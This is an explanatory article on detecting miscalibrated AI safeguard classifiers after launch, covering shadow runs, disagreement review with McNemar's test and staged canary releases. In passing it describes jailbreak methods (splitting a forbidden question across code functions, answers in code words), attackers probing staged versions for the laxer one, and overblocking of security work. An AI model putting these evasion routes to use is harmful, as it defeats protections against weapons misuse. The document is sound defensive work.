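# Monitoring and staged rollout for finding miscalibrated AI safeguards after launch

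## What a safeguard classifier does and how it goes wrong after launch

A safeguard classifier is an automated system that reads the requests sent to an AI model and the model's answers, and decides whether the model may respond. It is smaller than the model it protects. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run such classifiers around their language models, chiefly to stop people from getting help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The companies also train the models to decline such requests, but users keep finding unusual prompts, called jailbreaks, that get around the training.

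A classifier can block too much or too little. Its makers use test data to choose a balance between the two before launch, but live traffic may not resemble that data. A classifier is miscalibrated when its live error rates differ from those its operator intended. Miscalibration is hard to detect, mainly because one kind of error barely shows up in the figures an operator can easily see.

### From a score to a block

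Early classifiers judged the request and the answer separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes two ways to exploit this. An attacker can scatter a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and ask the model to piece it together, so that no part of the request looks harmful. Or the attacker can have the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that the answer looks harmless on its own.

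Anthropic's newer classifier therefore reads both the request and the model's answer. It scores the request first, then keeps scoring every few words as the model writes, so it can cut an answer off midway. Human testers who tried to break the system found less than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as in the older design, although the counts were small (13 weaknesses against 2). Some classifiers read only the request, including those for Google's Gemini models that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

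The classifier gives each exchange a score and flags the exchange if the score is above a threshold chosen by the operator. A lower threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also flags more harmless ones. Because some harmless requests closely resemble harmful ones, no threshold eliminates both errors, and the operator has to decide how much of one to accept to reduce the other. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of error rates in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Under that rule, lowering the threshold enough to flag one more percentage point of ordinary prompts is worthwhile only if it also catches more than ten additional percentage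 points of attacks.

When a classifier flags a request, the system can refuse it or send it to a less capable model, which is called a fallback. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such fallback. When the biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the company's Opus 5 model, which is less capable in biology, answers instead. The user still gets help, but from a model that could do less for someone building a weapon.

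Running an accurate classifier over every exchange takes a lot of computing, so operators often arrange two in a cascade. A first stage that needs little computing screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a slower, more accurate second stage. The first stage can raise many false alarms, because they only use computing time and no user sees them. In Anthropic's version, the first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that uses numbers the main model already computes. During a shadow run in December 2025, in which the system scored live traffic without affecting users, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. Google's cascade uses two thresholds. It passes prompts that score below the lower one, immediately flags those above the upper one, and sends those in between to a language model for a second check. In both designs, a harmful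 exchange that scores low at the first stage never reaches the second.

### The two errors and the safety margin

A false positive is a harmless exchange that the classifier flags. A false negative, or miss, is a harmful exchange that it does not flag. Both definitions need a standard of harm from outside the classifier. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) count a verdict as wrong when it conflicts with the operator's written policy, so the same verdict on the same exchange can be right at one company and wrong at another.

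Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to trigger on requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. These blocked requests make up the safety margin, which Anthropic made larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin reduces the number of harmful requests that get through. It also protects against weak jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that gets a request only slightly past the boundary reaches material that was probably harmless anyway.

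In a later post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. They should also block high-risk work, such as developing exploits, because the company cannot yet restrict it to people it trusts, though professionals do it legitimately. They let through many low-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but block a large fraction as the safety margin. They are not meant to block benign work such as debugging.

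A classifier that blocks a request to scan a public server may be working as designed. But if the operator accepted at launch that the classifier would flag one debugging request in a thousand, and it now flags one in fifty, the classifier is miscalibrated, even though each blocked programmer sees the same message as before. The operator can tell these cases apart only by comparing the current rate with the intended one, preferably for each kind of request, so it must have written the intended rates down. A safety margin can also become an excuse for overblocking. Anthropic's post describes blocks of benign work, too, as likely to be "false positives as part of the safety margin", and unless the size of the margin is stated, almost any excess of blocking would fit that description.

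### An example service

A hypothetical service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier flags 5,000 exchanges (a flag rate of 0.05%), including 90 of the 100 harmful ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,910 | 9,994,990 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 5,000 | 9,995,000 | 10,000,000 |

Of the 5,000 flags, 4,910, or about 98%, are false, even though the classifier catches nine in ten harmful exchanges and flags only about one in 2,000 harmless ones. Harmful exchanges are so rare, at one in 100,000, that even this low error rate produces far more false flags than true ones.

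Suppose the classifier gets worse and misses 50 of the 100 daily harmful exchanges instead of 10. It still flags the same 4,910 harmless exchanges, so total flags fall only from 5,000 to 4,960 a day. The miss rate has gone from 10% to 50% and the flag rate from 0.05% to 0.0496%. Chance alone would move a daily count of 5,000 up or down by about 70, and real traffic also varies with weekdays and holidays, so nobody watching the flag rate would notice. Even if the classifier missed all 100, the count would fall only to 4,910.

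The flag rate is an even worse signal of missed harm when that harm comes from new traffic. If attackers send 40 additional harmful exchanges a day and the classifier misses them all, the daily total stays at exactly 5,000 flags. Sandoval and Topcu make this point about block rates in general, because missed harm counts as passed traffic and leaves the number of blocks unchanged. Excess blocking is much easier to see. If the classifier began to flag twice as many harmless exchanges, the daily total would rise to 9,910.

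Published figures can blur the distinction. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the company's paper, gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, while the paper defines the same figure as the share of all queries refused. In the example service, those two quantities are 0.0491% and 0.05%, so confusing them barely affects an estimate of overblocking, but neither gives any information about misses.

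### Why calibration slips after launch

The most common suspected reason a classifier goes wrong after launch is that live traffic differs from the test data. One of the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested missed about 10% of attacks in short prompts and 88% of attacks in very long ones, which were mostly computer code. An operator that had tested only short prompts would have expected it to miss about 10% after launch. A threshold tuned on one dataset can also produce a different refusal rate on another. Cunningham and colleagues tuned their older and newer classifiers to the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, but on Anthropic's own traffic the older one refused 0.073% and the newer one 0.038%.

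Traffic also drifts after a successful launch. A service that began with students asking about homework may gradually gain users in hospital laboratories who ask about pathogens every day. Drift can increase misses or overblocking, but in Sandoval and Topcu's simulations it mostly produced misses. They added ten categories of harm, one at a time, to traffic screened by Llama Guard 3, an openly available safety classifier. Depending on the category, between about 10% and 41% of the added material was harmful and missed by the classifier, while overblocking stayed between zero and 7%. The categories came from a research dataset and were added on a schedule, so the proportions on a real service could be quite different.

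Attackers who adapt are a harder case because they look for the classifier's weak spots and keep exploiting them. An average miss rate measured before launch is a poor guide to how often the classifier will miss these attacks. Fixing a weak spot can also cause new errors. When outside researchers found a way around Fable 5's classifiers, Anthropic trained a new one that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

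A change in the written policy can immediately make a classifier wrong, even if the software and traffic stay the same. Sandoval and Topcu added a clause under which an assistant breaks the rules by agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if it then says nothing harmful. On one of their two datasets, two classifiers that had never learned this rule caught violations of it about twelve percentage points less often than violations of the rules they had learned. Policies can also become looser, as when Anthropic rewrote its biology rules in August 2026 to allow more health and educational questions. It retrained the classifier to match, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. If the old classifier had stayed in place under the new rules, much of what it blocked would have been blocked in error.

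The last cause is a software or configuration fault that switches the classifier off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in a risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use disabled the biological and chemical classifiers on platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on the company's models. The setting also disabled logging, so flagged traffic left no record to review.

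Anthropic later had one of its models review every message the contractors had sent. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Nearly all came from the company's own teams or from deliberate testing, and staff who read the remaining 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring about the contractors, though the automated review could have missed some misuse. The episode is less reassuring about Anthropic's operations, because the fault lasted eleven months and the company wrote that finding it made it more likely that similar faults existed.

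### Loud errors and silent ones

Users who hit a false positive know that something went wrong, and many of them report it. Vaughan (2026) lists public bug reports from users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, including one that calls the app "operationally unusable" for defensive security work. Vaughan says the people affected are disproportionately security professionals and infrastructure engineers, whose ordinary vocabulary resembles an attacker's. A list like this shows that a problem exists and roughly where, but not how common it is, because it doesn't include a count of the requests that went through normally.

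Fallback to another model can reduce complaints about a safeguard, because a user who isn't told about the switch may see only a weaker answer and blame the model. OpenAI planned to notify Codex users when its checks had rerouted them, according to a company message quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*.

Misses produce no complaints. Someone who wanted help with an attack and got it has every reason to keep quiet, and the operator's records show what looks like an ordinary successful exchange. If harm follows, it happens later and elsewhere, and may never be traced back to the conversation. In the example service, users have cause to complain about 4,910 exchanges a day, but not about the 10 misses. An operator that adjusts its classifier in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen it. Each time it does, complaints fall quickly and visibly, while any rise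 in misses goes unreported.

So the work has to start before a new classifier can affect anyone. The operator first runs it in shadow on live traffic to see what it would have blocked, then releases it in stages, starting with a small share of users so that a bad setting harms few people. Once the classifier is live, the operator has to measure the two errors separately. Reviewing a sample of flags is enough to find false positives, but the misses are among the 9,995,000 exchanges the classifier didn't flag. These measurements provide a baseline for alarms. Before the first alarm goes off, the operator needs to have decided what will trigger a rollback, the return to an earlier version or setting, and which version is safe to return to.

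## Running a new classifier in shadow before it can block anything

During a shadow run, the old classifier still decides what users see, and the new one's verdicts only go into a log. The method is older than AI safeguards. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) describes how Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attack, tests firewall rules in a "simulate" mode. Customers' traffic passes through the new rule, which blocks nothing, and the company measures how often the rule would have been wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this step after offline tests and before a canary release, in which the change takes effect for a small share of traffic.

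Tests on public data can't replace a shadow run, as Anthropic's figures show.

### From a provisional threshold to a log of scores

The operator needs a starting threshold and can set one using a public collection of chats. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's first paper on its current type of safeguard, Sharma, Tong and colleagues used one classifier for requests and another for answers, each with its own threshold. They tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives. For example, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate on multi-turn WildChat conversations by at most half a percentage point. They also set limits for single-turn conversations and for OR-Bench, a collection of prompts for measuring excessive refusal.

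The public sample has to be large. If the operator wants to flag 0.1% of conversations and tunes the threshold on 10,000 of them, the threshold depends on about 10 flagged conversations, and the same threshold could easily flag 6 or 14 in another sample of the same size. With 100,000 conversations, it depends on about 100, and chance affects it much less.

The operator then runs the classifier on live traffic without letting it block anything, and logs each exchange's score as well as its verdict. The operator can use the scores to work out how many exchanges any other threshold would have flagged, without repeating the run.

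The log will have two gaps. In a cascade, the second stage scores only what the first stage passes on, so the log will lack second-stage scores for exchanges that only a looser first stage would have passed on. The operator can fill this gap by sending a small random sample of all traffic straight to the second stage. The other gap arises because the old classifier is still cutting off answers. The new classifier then sees only a fragment, which it may score lower than the full answer. It might have flagged some of the exchanges that only the old classifier flagged if it had seen one more sentence.

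Each score also needs a segment label (subject, language, product or customer type), because an average can hide poor performance on one group. The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues built against chemical weapons raised refusals on ordinary Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, they blocked 3.4% that the model would have answered, about nine times that increase. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad academic test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test, so a professional chemist would have had a far worse experience than the average user.

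Finally, the operator should compare the number of exchanges scored in each segment with the number served. If a segment has traffic but no scores, the classifier isn't running there. This check could have exposed the fault that left Anthropic's contractor platforms unprotected for eleven months, but only if the company had listed those platforms as a segment. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had not considered them as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report.

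### What Anthropic found on live traffic

Sharma and colleagues had put resistance to attack ahead of everything else, and their prototype for the first paper refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. It would have looked like a success if judged only on attack tests, because outside testers spent thousands of hours on it without fully breaking it.

The researchers measured the 0.38-point rise on a later version, using 5,000 conversations drawn at random from free and paying users of Claude.ai, so it amounts to 19 extra refusals. Anthropic said when it announced the paper that the rise was not statistically significant. With only 19 cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

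Cunningham and colleagues ran a much larger test of the successor system, in shadow on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The first stage escalated roughly 5.5% of traffic, and the second stage cleared about 99% of those exchanges, which left the flag rate of 0.05%.

Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. The improvement is probably large, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The first is the rate of extra refusals in a sample of conversations, and the second is the rate of flagged queries over a month on a different model. Even if both measured the same thing, the uncertainty in the first would mean the drop could be anywhere from about 78% to 92%.

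Cunningham and colleagues also give live refusal rates for three earlier systems. They had tuned these systems to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, although for the two-stage cascade that rate was for the second stage running alone. The last column shows each live rate multiplied by the example service's 10 million daily exchanges.

| System | Model it guarded | Rate set on WildChat | Live rate | Flags a day in the example service |
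|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.1% | 0.073% | 7,300 |
| Single classifier for whole exchanges | Claude Opus 4 | 0.1% | 0.038% | 3,800 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 0.1% (second stage alone) | 0.036% | 3,600 |
| Cascade with a probe as first stage | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not given | 0.050% | 5,000 |

The paper reports these rates for the first week after deployment, though its text attributes the last rate to the month-long shadow run.

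All three systems with a WildChat setting refused less on live traffic than on WildChat, and the same setting led to live rates that differed by a factor of two. WildChat may contain more borderline material than Anthropic's customers send. Part of the cascade's gap follows from its design, because an exchange now has to pass two stages before the system refuses it. The figures can't show how much of the fall from 0.073% to 0.038% came from the better classifier, because the two systems guarded different models, which people may use for different work.

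A gap between the expected and live refusal rates can hide overblocking. Suppose an operator expects to refuse 0.1% of exchanges because that was the rate on WildChat, but the live rate is 0.038%. If overblocking then doubles the live rate to 0.076%, it is still below the expected rate, so the operator has no reason to investigate. The gap also matters for safety, because an operator willing to refuse 0.1% of exchanges could lower the threshold and catch more harmful ones while staying within that limit. It can discover this only by measuring the rate on its own traffic.

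### Reviewing the exchanges on which two versions disagree

Two versions of a classifier can have the same flag rate but block different people. Suppose the operator of the example service runs a new version in shadow beside the live one on a million exchanges. Each version flags 500 exchanges, but only 350 of those flags overlap.

| | New version flags | New version passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
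| Old version flags | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Old version passes | 150 | 999,350 | 999,500 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

The old and new versions both flag 0.05% of exchanges, so a chart of flag rates would show no change. But the new version would block 150 exchanges that now go through, and let through 150 that the old version blocks.

Reviewers should label these 300 exchanges as harmful or harmless, because the two versions disagree on each one and exactly one of them is right. Labelling exchanges where the versions agree wouldn't show which is more accurate, since both are right or both are wrong.

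Quinn McNemar introduced a statistical test for this situation in 1947. According to *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich found it preferable to a test that just compares two classifiers' proportions of correct answers. McNemar's test uses only the disagreements. Let *b* be the number on which only the old version is right, and *c* the number on which only the new version is right. If neither version is better, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and *b* and *c* should come out close together. The test measures how far apart they are:

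$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time. With 300 disagreements, a split of 168 to 132 is just enough to exceed 3.84. The formula is an approximation that needs a reasonable number of cases. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses it for 25 or more disagreements and calculates the exact coin-toss probability for fewer.

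The test can mislead when it is applied to all 300 labels at once. A million exchanges in the example service contain about 10 harmful ones, of which the old version catches 9. Suppose reviewers find 3 harmful exchanges among the 150 that only the old version flagged, and 1 among the 150 that only the new version flagged. The old version is then right on 152 disagreements (3 harmful and 149 harmless) and the new one on 148. The test statistic is 0.03, which is no sign of a difference. Yet the new version catches only 7 of the 10 harmful exchanges. This drop barely affects the result because the test gives the 4 harmful disagreements, which matter most, the same weight as the 296 harmless ones.

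The operator should therefore test the two kinds separately. On harmless exchanges, the old version made 147 false flags that the new one avoided, and the new one made 149 that the old one avoided, so users would see about as much overblocking as before. On harmful exchanges, the old version caught three that the new one missed, and the new one caught one that the old one missed. If the two versions were equally good at catching harmful exchanges, four such disagreements would split at least this unevenly five times in eight, so the result is only weak evidence that the new version is worse.

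More traffic can settle the question. A full day of the example service has 10 million exchanges, and at the same proportions the harmful disagreements would split 30 to 10. The test then gives 9.0, and a result at least that large would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand, so the operator would have good reason to keep the old version. The operator would have to label 3,000 exchanges instead of 300. Stopping with too few examples is a common mistake with this test. In a simulation in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), the test had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a real difference between two classifiers with 500 examples, and a nearly 80% chance with 2,000.

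The same reasoning changes how to interpret the result from Anthropic's 5,000 conversations. The published error bars were calculated as if the guarded and unguarded systems had separate samples. If both systems handled the same conversations, and the classifiers could only add refusals, then 19 verdicts changed, all in the same direction. Nineteen fair coin tosses would all land the same way about four times in a million. In that case, the rise in refusals was almost certainly real, and only its size was uncertain.

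A disagreement review has weaknesses of its own. The test assumes that the cases are independent, so if one customer's program sends a hundred nearly identical requests, the operator should count them as one. Reviewers may favour the version they expect to be better, so they should not know which version flagged an exchange. The review also misses harmful exchanges that both versions pass. Those are among the other 999,350, and finding them takes other methods, such as a second classifier that makes different mistakes.

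### Fixing the threshold and the reference rates

Once reviewers have labeled the disagreements, the operator can use the labels and the stored scores to choose the final threshold. If it moves the threshold, the list of disagreements changes too, and reviewers have to label the new ones before anyone relies on the comparison.

The operator then records the flag rate and the escalation rate at the chosen setting, for all traffic and for each segment, along with how much each rate normally varies over a week. Later alarms will compare live traffic with these figures. The run has to last long enough to measure the rates reliably in small segments. A segment with 20,000 exchanges a day and a flag rate of 0.05% has about 10 flags a day, and chance alone can move that to 5 or 15. A month gives about 300 flags, which chance rarely moves by more than 35. Anthropic's run was long enough for that,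 but it fell over Christmas, when people may use a chatbot differently than in a working month.

The people who read the results have usually built the classifier and want to release it, so they should decide beforehand what result would be good enough. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a small-scale example. Wu, an independent researcher, built a detector for fabricated content in an AI agent system's output and wrote down the conditions for switching it on before reading the shadow data. The first shadow run exposed a systematic false positive. Wu fixed it, and the next 26 days were clean.

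Once live, the detector flagged nothing in the 12 days for which Wu has data. Following the rules fixed in advance, Wu reported its precision (the share of flags that are correct) as undefined and did not count the lack of flags as a success. Wu was right, because the detector had caught none of four failures of a kind it was not built for in offline tests, so the lack of flags could mean that nothing went wrong or that the detector missed it. One person's study of their own system is weak evidence that written conditions lead to better decisions in general, but writing them down takes almost no effort and makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

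### Where a shadow run falls short

A classifier running in shadow can still take down the service, even though it blocks nobody. On 2 July 2019, Cloudflare released a firewall rule in simulate mode to detect a common type of attack on websites. The rule contained a badly written search pattern that took a huge amount of computing to check some text. Within minutes, it had used up the processing capacity for web traffic across Cloudflare's worldwide network. Graham-Cumming, then the company's chief technology officer, heard that 80% of traffic was gone. Websites behind the network showed error pages for 27 minutes.

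The automated tests checked whether the rules blocked and allowed the right traffic, but not how much computing they used. Weeks earlier, engineers had accidentally removed a protection against patterns that use too much computing. Cloudflare released ordinary software first to employees, then to a few customers and later to everyone, but firewall rules skipped those stages so that the company could respond quickly to new attacks. The rule that caused the outage was not an emergency, yet it reached every machine in seconds. The outage also locked engineers out of the tools they needed to stop it. Cloudflare later decided to release rules in stages too, except when responding to active attacks.

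Removing a component that doesn't affect users can also be dangerous. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare engineers switched off an internal tool for testing firewall rules because it had no effect on customers' traffic (Cloudflare, 2025). They used a system that changes settings on all servers within seconds, and the change triggered an old programming error. The resulting outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the company's web traffic.

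An operator can reduce this risk by running the shadow classifier on a copy of the traffic, on separate machines with a strict limit on computing time, and by starting with a small share of traffic. But if the classifier runs fully separately, the operator can't learn from the run whether it would slow down real answers. Full separation is also hard for a probe, which can't run apart from the main model.

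A shadow run also doesn't test the blocking itself. During Anthropic's first round of outside testing, a software error let participants receive up to 128 tokens (fragments of words) after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer. A log of shadow scores would not have revealed the error. Wu's live mode silently did nothing at first. An operator can catch such faults by sending requests that the classifier is certain to flag and checking that the answer stops.

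How people will respond to being blocked is the hardest thing to predict from a shadow run. Someone who hits a false positive may rephrase the request five times and cause five more flags, which would push the live rate above the shadow rate. The live rate can also be lower, because in a shadow run the conversation continues after the first flag and may produce several more that a real block would have prevented. Users also have no blocks to complain about during a shadow run, so the operator doesn't learn which false positives they find intolerable.

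Attackers have no reason to change their methods while nothing stops them, but they may adapt once a classifier starts blocking them. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get forbidden answers to eight questions past its classifiers. According to Anthropic's account of the trial, nobody managed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. The classifiers had not changed, so the participants had probably learned from being blocked. They also had an automatic grader to tell them when they had succeeded, which real attackers would lack. Even so, a miss rate measured in shadow is likely to be lower than the rate after attackers have had time to practise. The operator will see that practice, and the retries and complaints of ordinary users, only once the classifier starts to block real requests.

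## Releasing a safeguard change in stages

In a canary release, a method from ordinary software operations, an operator applies a change to a small share of live traffic and compares that share with the rest before expanding the release. A new version of a safeguard classifier first blocks users at this stage. The method is good at finding severe overblocking but almost useless for finding misses.

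### How a canary release works

*Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's Site Reliability Engineering workbook, uses the example of a faulty release that fails 20% of requests. If the operator sends the release to only 5% of traffic, 1% of all requests fail instead of 20%. On a chart of the whole service, that 1% could be mistaken for ordinary errors, so the operator has to plot the group with the change (the canary group) separately from the group without it (the control group) to see the 20% failure rate clearly.

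The operator has to run the two groups at the same time. If they switch everyone over on a Monday and compare the results with Sunday's, the comparison will also reflect any differences between weekday and weekend use.

The operator also has to choose which metrics to compare. Google recommends ranking them by how well they indicate problems that users would notice, and keeping perhaps a dozen at most. Each metric needs a definition of acceptable behaviour. If the definitions are too strict, the comparison will block good releases and engineers will learn to ignore it. For a classifier, the flag rate should rank first, followed by the share of exchanges escalated to the second stage, the delay added to each answer, and the share of exchanges that received a score at all. Some of these metrics also need fixed limits, because the two groups share systems and a comparison between them can miss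 a fault that affects both.

Google advises running one canary release at a time, because overlapping changes affect each other's metrics. At an AI company, this rule should also cover changes to the main model, because a new model changes the answers that the classifier checks.

If the canary group does about as well as the control group, the operator widens the release. If it does clearly worse, the operator rolls the change back. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* describes the small early stage as a screen for gross failures, such as a fivefold rise in crashes. Finer comparisons come in later stages, at 10% and 50% of traffic. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* reports that Waze, the navigation app, estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. That is a company's estimate about its own service, and a classifier's failures may be harder to see than an app's.

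### Automating the comparison

Netflix and Google built Kayenta, a free tool that compares the groups and decides whether to continue. *Introducing Kayenta* (Kaul and Phillips) describes a typical arrangement in which a small share of traffic, such as 1%, goes to servers with the change. Newly started servers running the old version are the control group. The long-running servers handle the rest of the traffic but are excluded from the comparison, because a server that has just started can behave differently from one that has run for weeks.

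Users can cause a similar effect that a fresh control group can't remove. People who have learned to phrase their requests around the old classifier may trigger the new one until they adjust, so the flag rate in the first days of a canary release may be higher than the long-term rate.

Kayenta plugs into the release system Spinnaker, whose guide *How canary judgment works* sets out Kayenta's default rules. For each metric, the tool takes a series of measurements from each group and applies the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether one group's values tend to be higher than the other's. A metric fails only if the difference is statistically significant at 98% confidence and larger than the operator allows. The score is the percentage of metrics that pass, optionally weighted. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests passing a release at 95 or above and treating 75 as the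 lower limit for a marginal result, which can go to a person. With ten equally weighted metrics, one failure gives a score of 90, so a person decides. Three failures give 70, and the tool rolls the release back. The operator can also mark a metric as critical, so that a large enough change in it sets the score to zero.

Some of these defaults suit websites better than safeguards. In the example service, a 1% canary group produces about 50 flags a day, so about 97% of minutes have none. If the operator gave Kayenta per-minute flag counts and the canary group's flag rate doubled, most minutes in both groups would still show zero, and the test would find no typical difference. Comparing total counts over a day or more would work better.

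The tool also ignores a metric with no data, unless at least half of all the metrics are missing. A fault that switched off a classifier together with its logs, as happened on Anthropic's contractor platforms, could therefore pass the tool's checks. To prevent this, the operator can mark the flag rate as a metric that must have data. The operator should also set the tool to treat a fall in flags, and not only a rise, as a problem, since a classifier that has stopped working produces no false positives.

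### Choosing who gets the change

The operator can assign individual requests to the canary group at random, or assign whole accounts. Assigning requests at random gives a cleaner sample, but the same person may be blocked, resend the request and get through. The groups also affect each other, because a refusal from the new classifier changes the user's next request, which the old classifier may screen.

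Assigning by request also helps attackers. Suppose the new classifier is looser and handles 1% of requests. Someone who resends a forbidden request 100 times has a 63% chance of reaching the looser version at least once. If the operator assigns by account, the attacker needs 100 accounts for the same chance, which takes more work and is easier to notice. Accounts are the better unit for most safeguards. A business account with thousands of users could dominate a small group, though, so the operator should deliberately spread the largest customers between the groups.

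Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the company releases new software to its own employees first, then to free users, and then to paying customers. That order limits the commercial damage, but it would be a poor test of a biology classifier because employees and free users probably include few hospital laboratories. A random sample from every user segment gives a fairer comparison.

The order should also depend on whether the change makes the classifier stricter or looser. A stricter version can start with free users, who probably lose the least if it wrongly blocks them. A looser version should start with customers whose identity the operator has checked, because its mistakes help attackers, and free accounts are the easiest for attackers to open.

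### How many exchanges the comparison needs

Suppose the old version flags 0.05% of exchanges, and the operator wants to know whether the new one flags 0.10%. The standard formula for the number of exchanges needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two flag rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the rates are really equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing the rise if it is real. The answer is about 47,000 exchanges per group, which would produce about 24 flags in the control group and 47 in the canary group.

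Detecting a rise from 0.05% to 0.06% takes about 860,000 exchanges per group, because the gap is a fifth as large and the number required grows with the inverse square of the gap. Making the control group much larger than the canary group reduces the number needed in the canary group, but only by up to roughly half.

The formula assumes that the exchanges are independent, but retries and automated requests produce flags in clusters. If every flagged user triggers five flags, then 50 flags come from only 10 people, and chance moves the total much more. The operator has to multiply the sample size by

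$$\frac{\text{average of } k^2}{\text{average of } k}$$

where *k* is the number of flags per flagged user. With five flags each, the factor is 5, which raises the two requirements to about 235,000 and 4.3 million exchanges. Uneven repetition is worse. If nine users have one flag each and a tenth has 11, the average is only two flags per user, but the factor is 6.5. The operator can avoid most of this by counting flagged users instead of flags, although it then overlooks people who are blocked again and again.

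The table shows how long the example service would need at each stage, with a control group of the same size.

| Share in the canary group | Doubling to 0.10%, independent exchanges | Doubling, five flags per flagged user | Rise to 0.06%, independent exchanges | Rise to 0.06%, five flags per flagged user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 hours | 2.4 days | 9 days | 43 days |
| 10% | 1 hour | 6 hours | 21 hours | 4 days |
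| 50% | 14 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 21 hours |

A sensible schedule would be three days at 1% to catch a doubling, then a week at 10% to catch smaller rises. An hour at 10% would meet the numerical requirement, but it would mostly test users in countries where people were awake at the time. The schedule also assumes that the operator tests only once, at the end. An operator who checks every hour and stops the release at the first significant result will stop good releases far more than 5% of the time, unless the test corrects for repeated checks.

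Small segments need a larger share of their traffic on the new version. A segment with 20,000 exchanges a day contributes only 200 a day to a 1% canary group, so detecting a doubling there would take about 235 days even if the exchanges were independent. Splitting the segment equally between the two versions shortens this to five days. This exposes more of those customers to a possible mistake, but the alternative is to release the change to all of them without knowing how it affects them.

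### Why a canary release can't measure misses

At 1% of traffic, the example service's canary group receives about one harmful exchange a day. The old classifier misses 10% of harmful exchanges. If the new one misses 50%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 20 harmful exchanges in each group, or nearly three weeks, even if the operator were told about every harmful exchange. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% would take about 200 in each group, or more than six months.

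Nobody tells the operator which exchanges are harmful, and the flag rate barely changes when the safeguard misses one. Widening the release to 10% brings in ten harmful exchanges a day, but the operator still can't tell which they are.

An automated comparison that looks only for increases will approve a classifier that the operator has loosened too far, because the canary group will have fewer flags, fewer complaints and slightly faster answers. The operator therefore needs separate evidence about misses before the release starts, mainly from attack tests. During the release, it can send known attacks through both versions to check that the new one still blocks them. It can also keep the old classifier running in shadow on the canary group, so that reviewers can read what the old version would have blocked. Neither check finds new attacks that both versions miss.

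### Attackers and urgent fixes

Staging creates a security risk because attackers can look for the laxer version while two are live. They can work out which version they face by sending borderline requests and seeing which go through. Anthropic acknowledged in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that people can probe visible safeguards. Assigning versions by account slows this down but doesn't prevent it, and attackers who trade accounts could share what they find.

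When the new version fixes a known weakness, everyone outside the canary group stays exposed. If attackers send the example service 40 harmful exchanges a day that only the new version would catch, about 36 still get through each day the release stays at 10%. Before the 2019 outage, Cloudflare let firewall rules skip its release stages because of the same concern. Years later, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare were still sending out other protective updates all at once.

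CrowdStrike makes security software that runs on its customers' computers. It released new versions to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone. It also frequently updated the patterns the software looks for, and those updates skipped these stages. On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, the company sent out one such update, which crashed Windows machines that received it. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), but that didn't fix the machines that had already crashed. By 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of machines were online.

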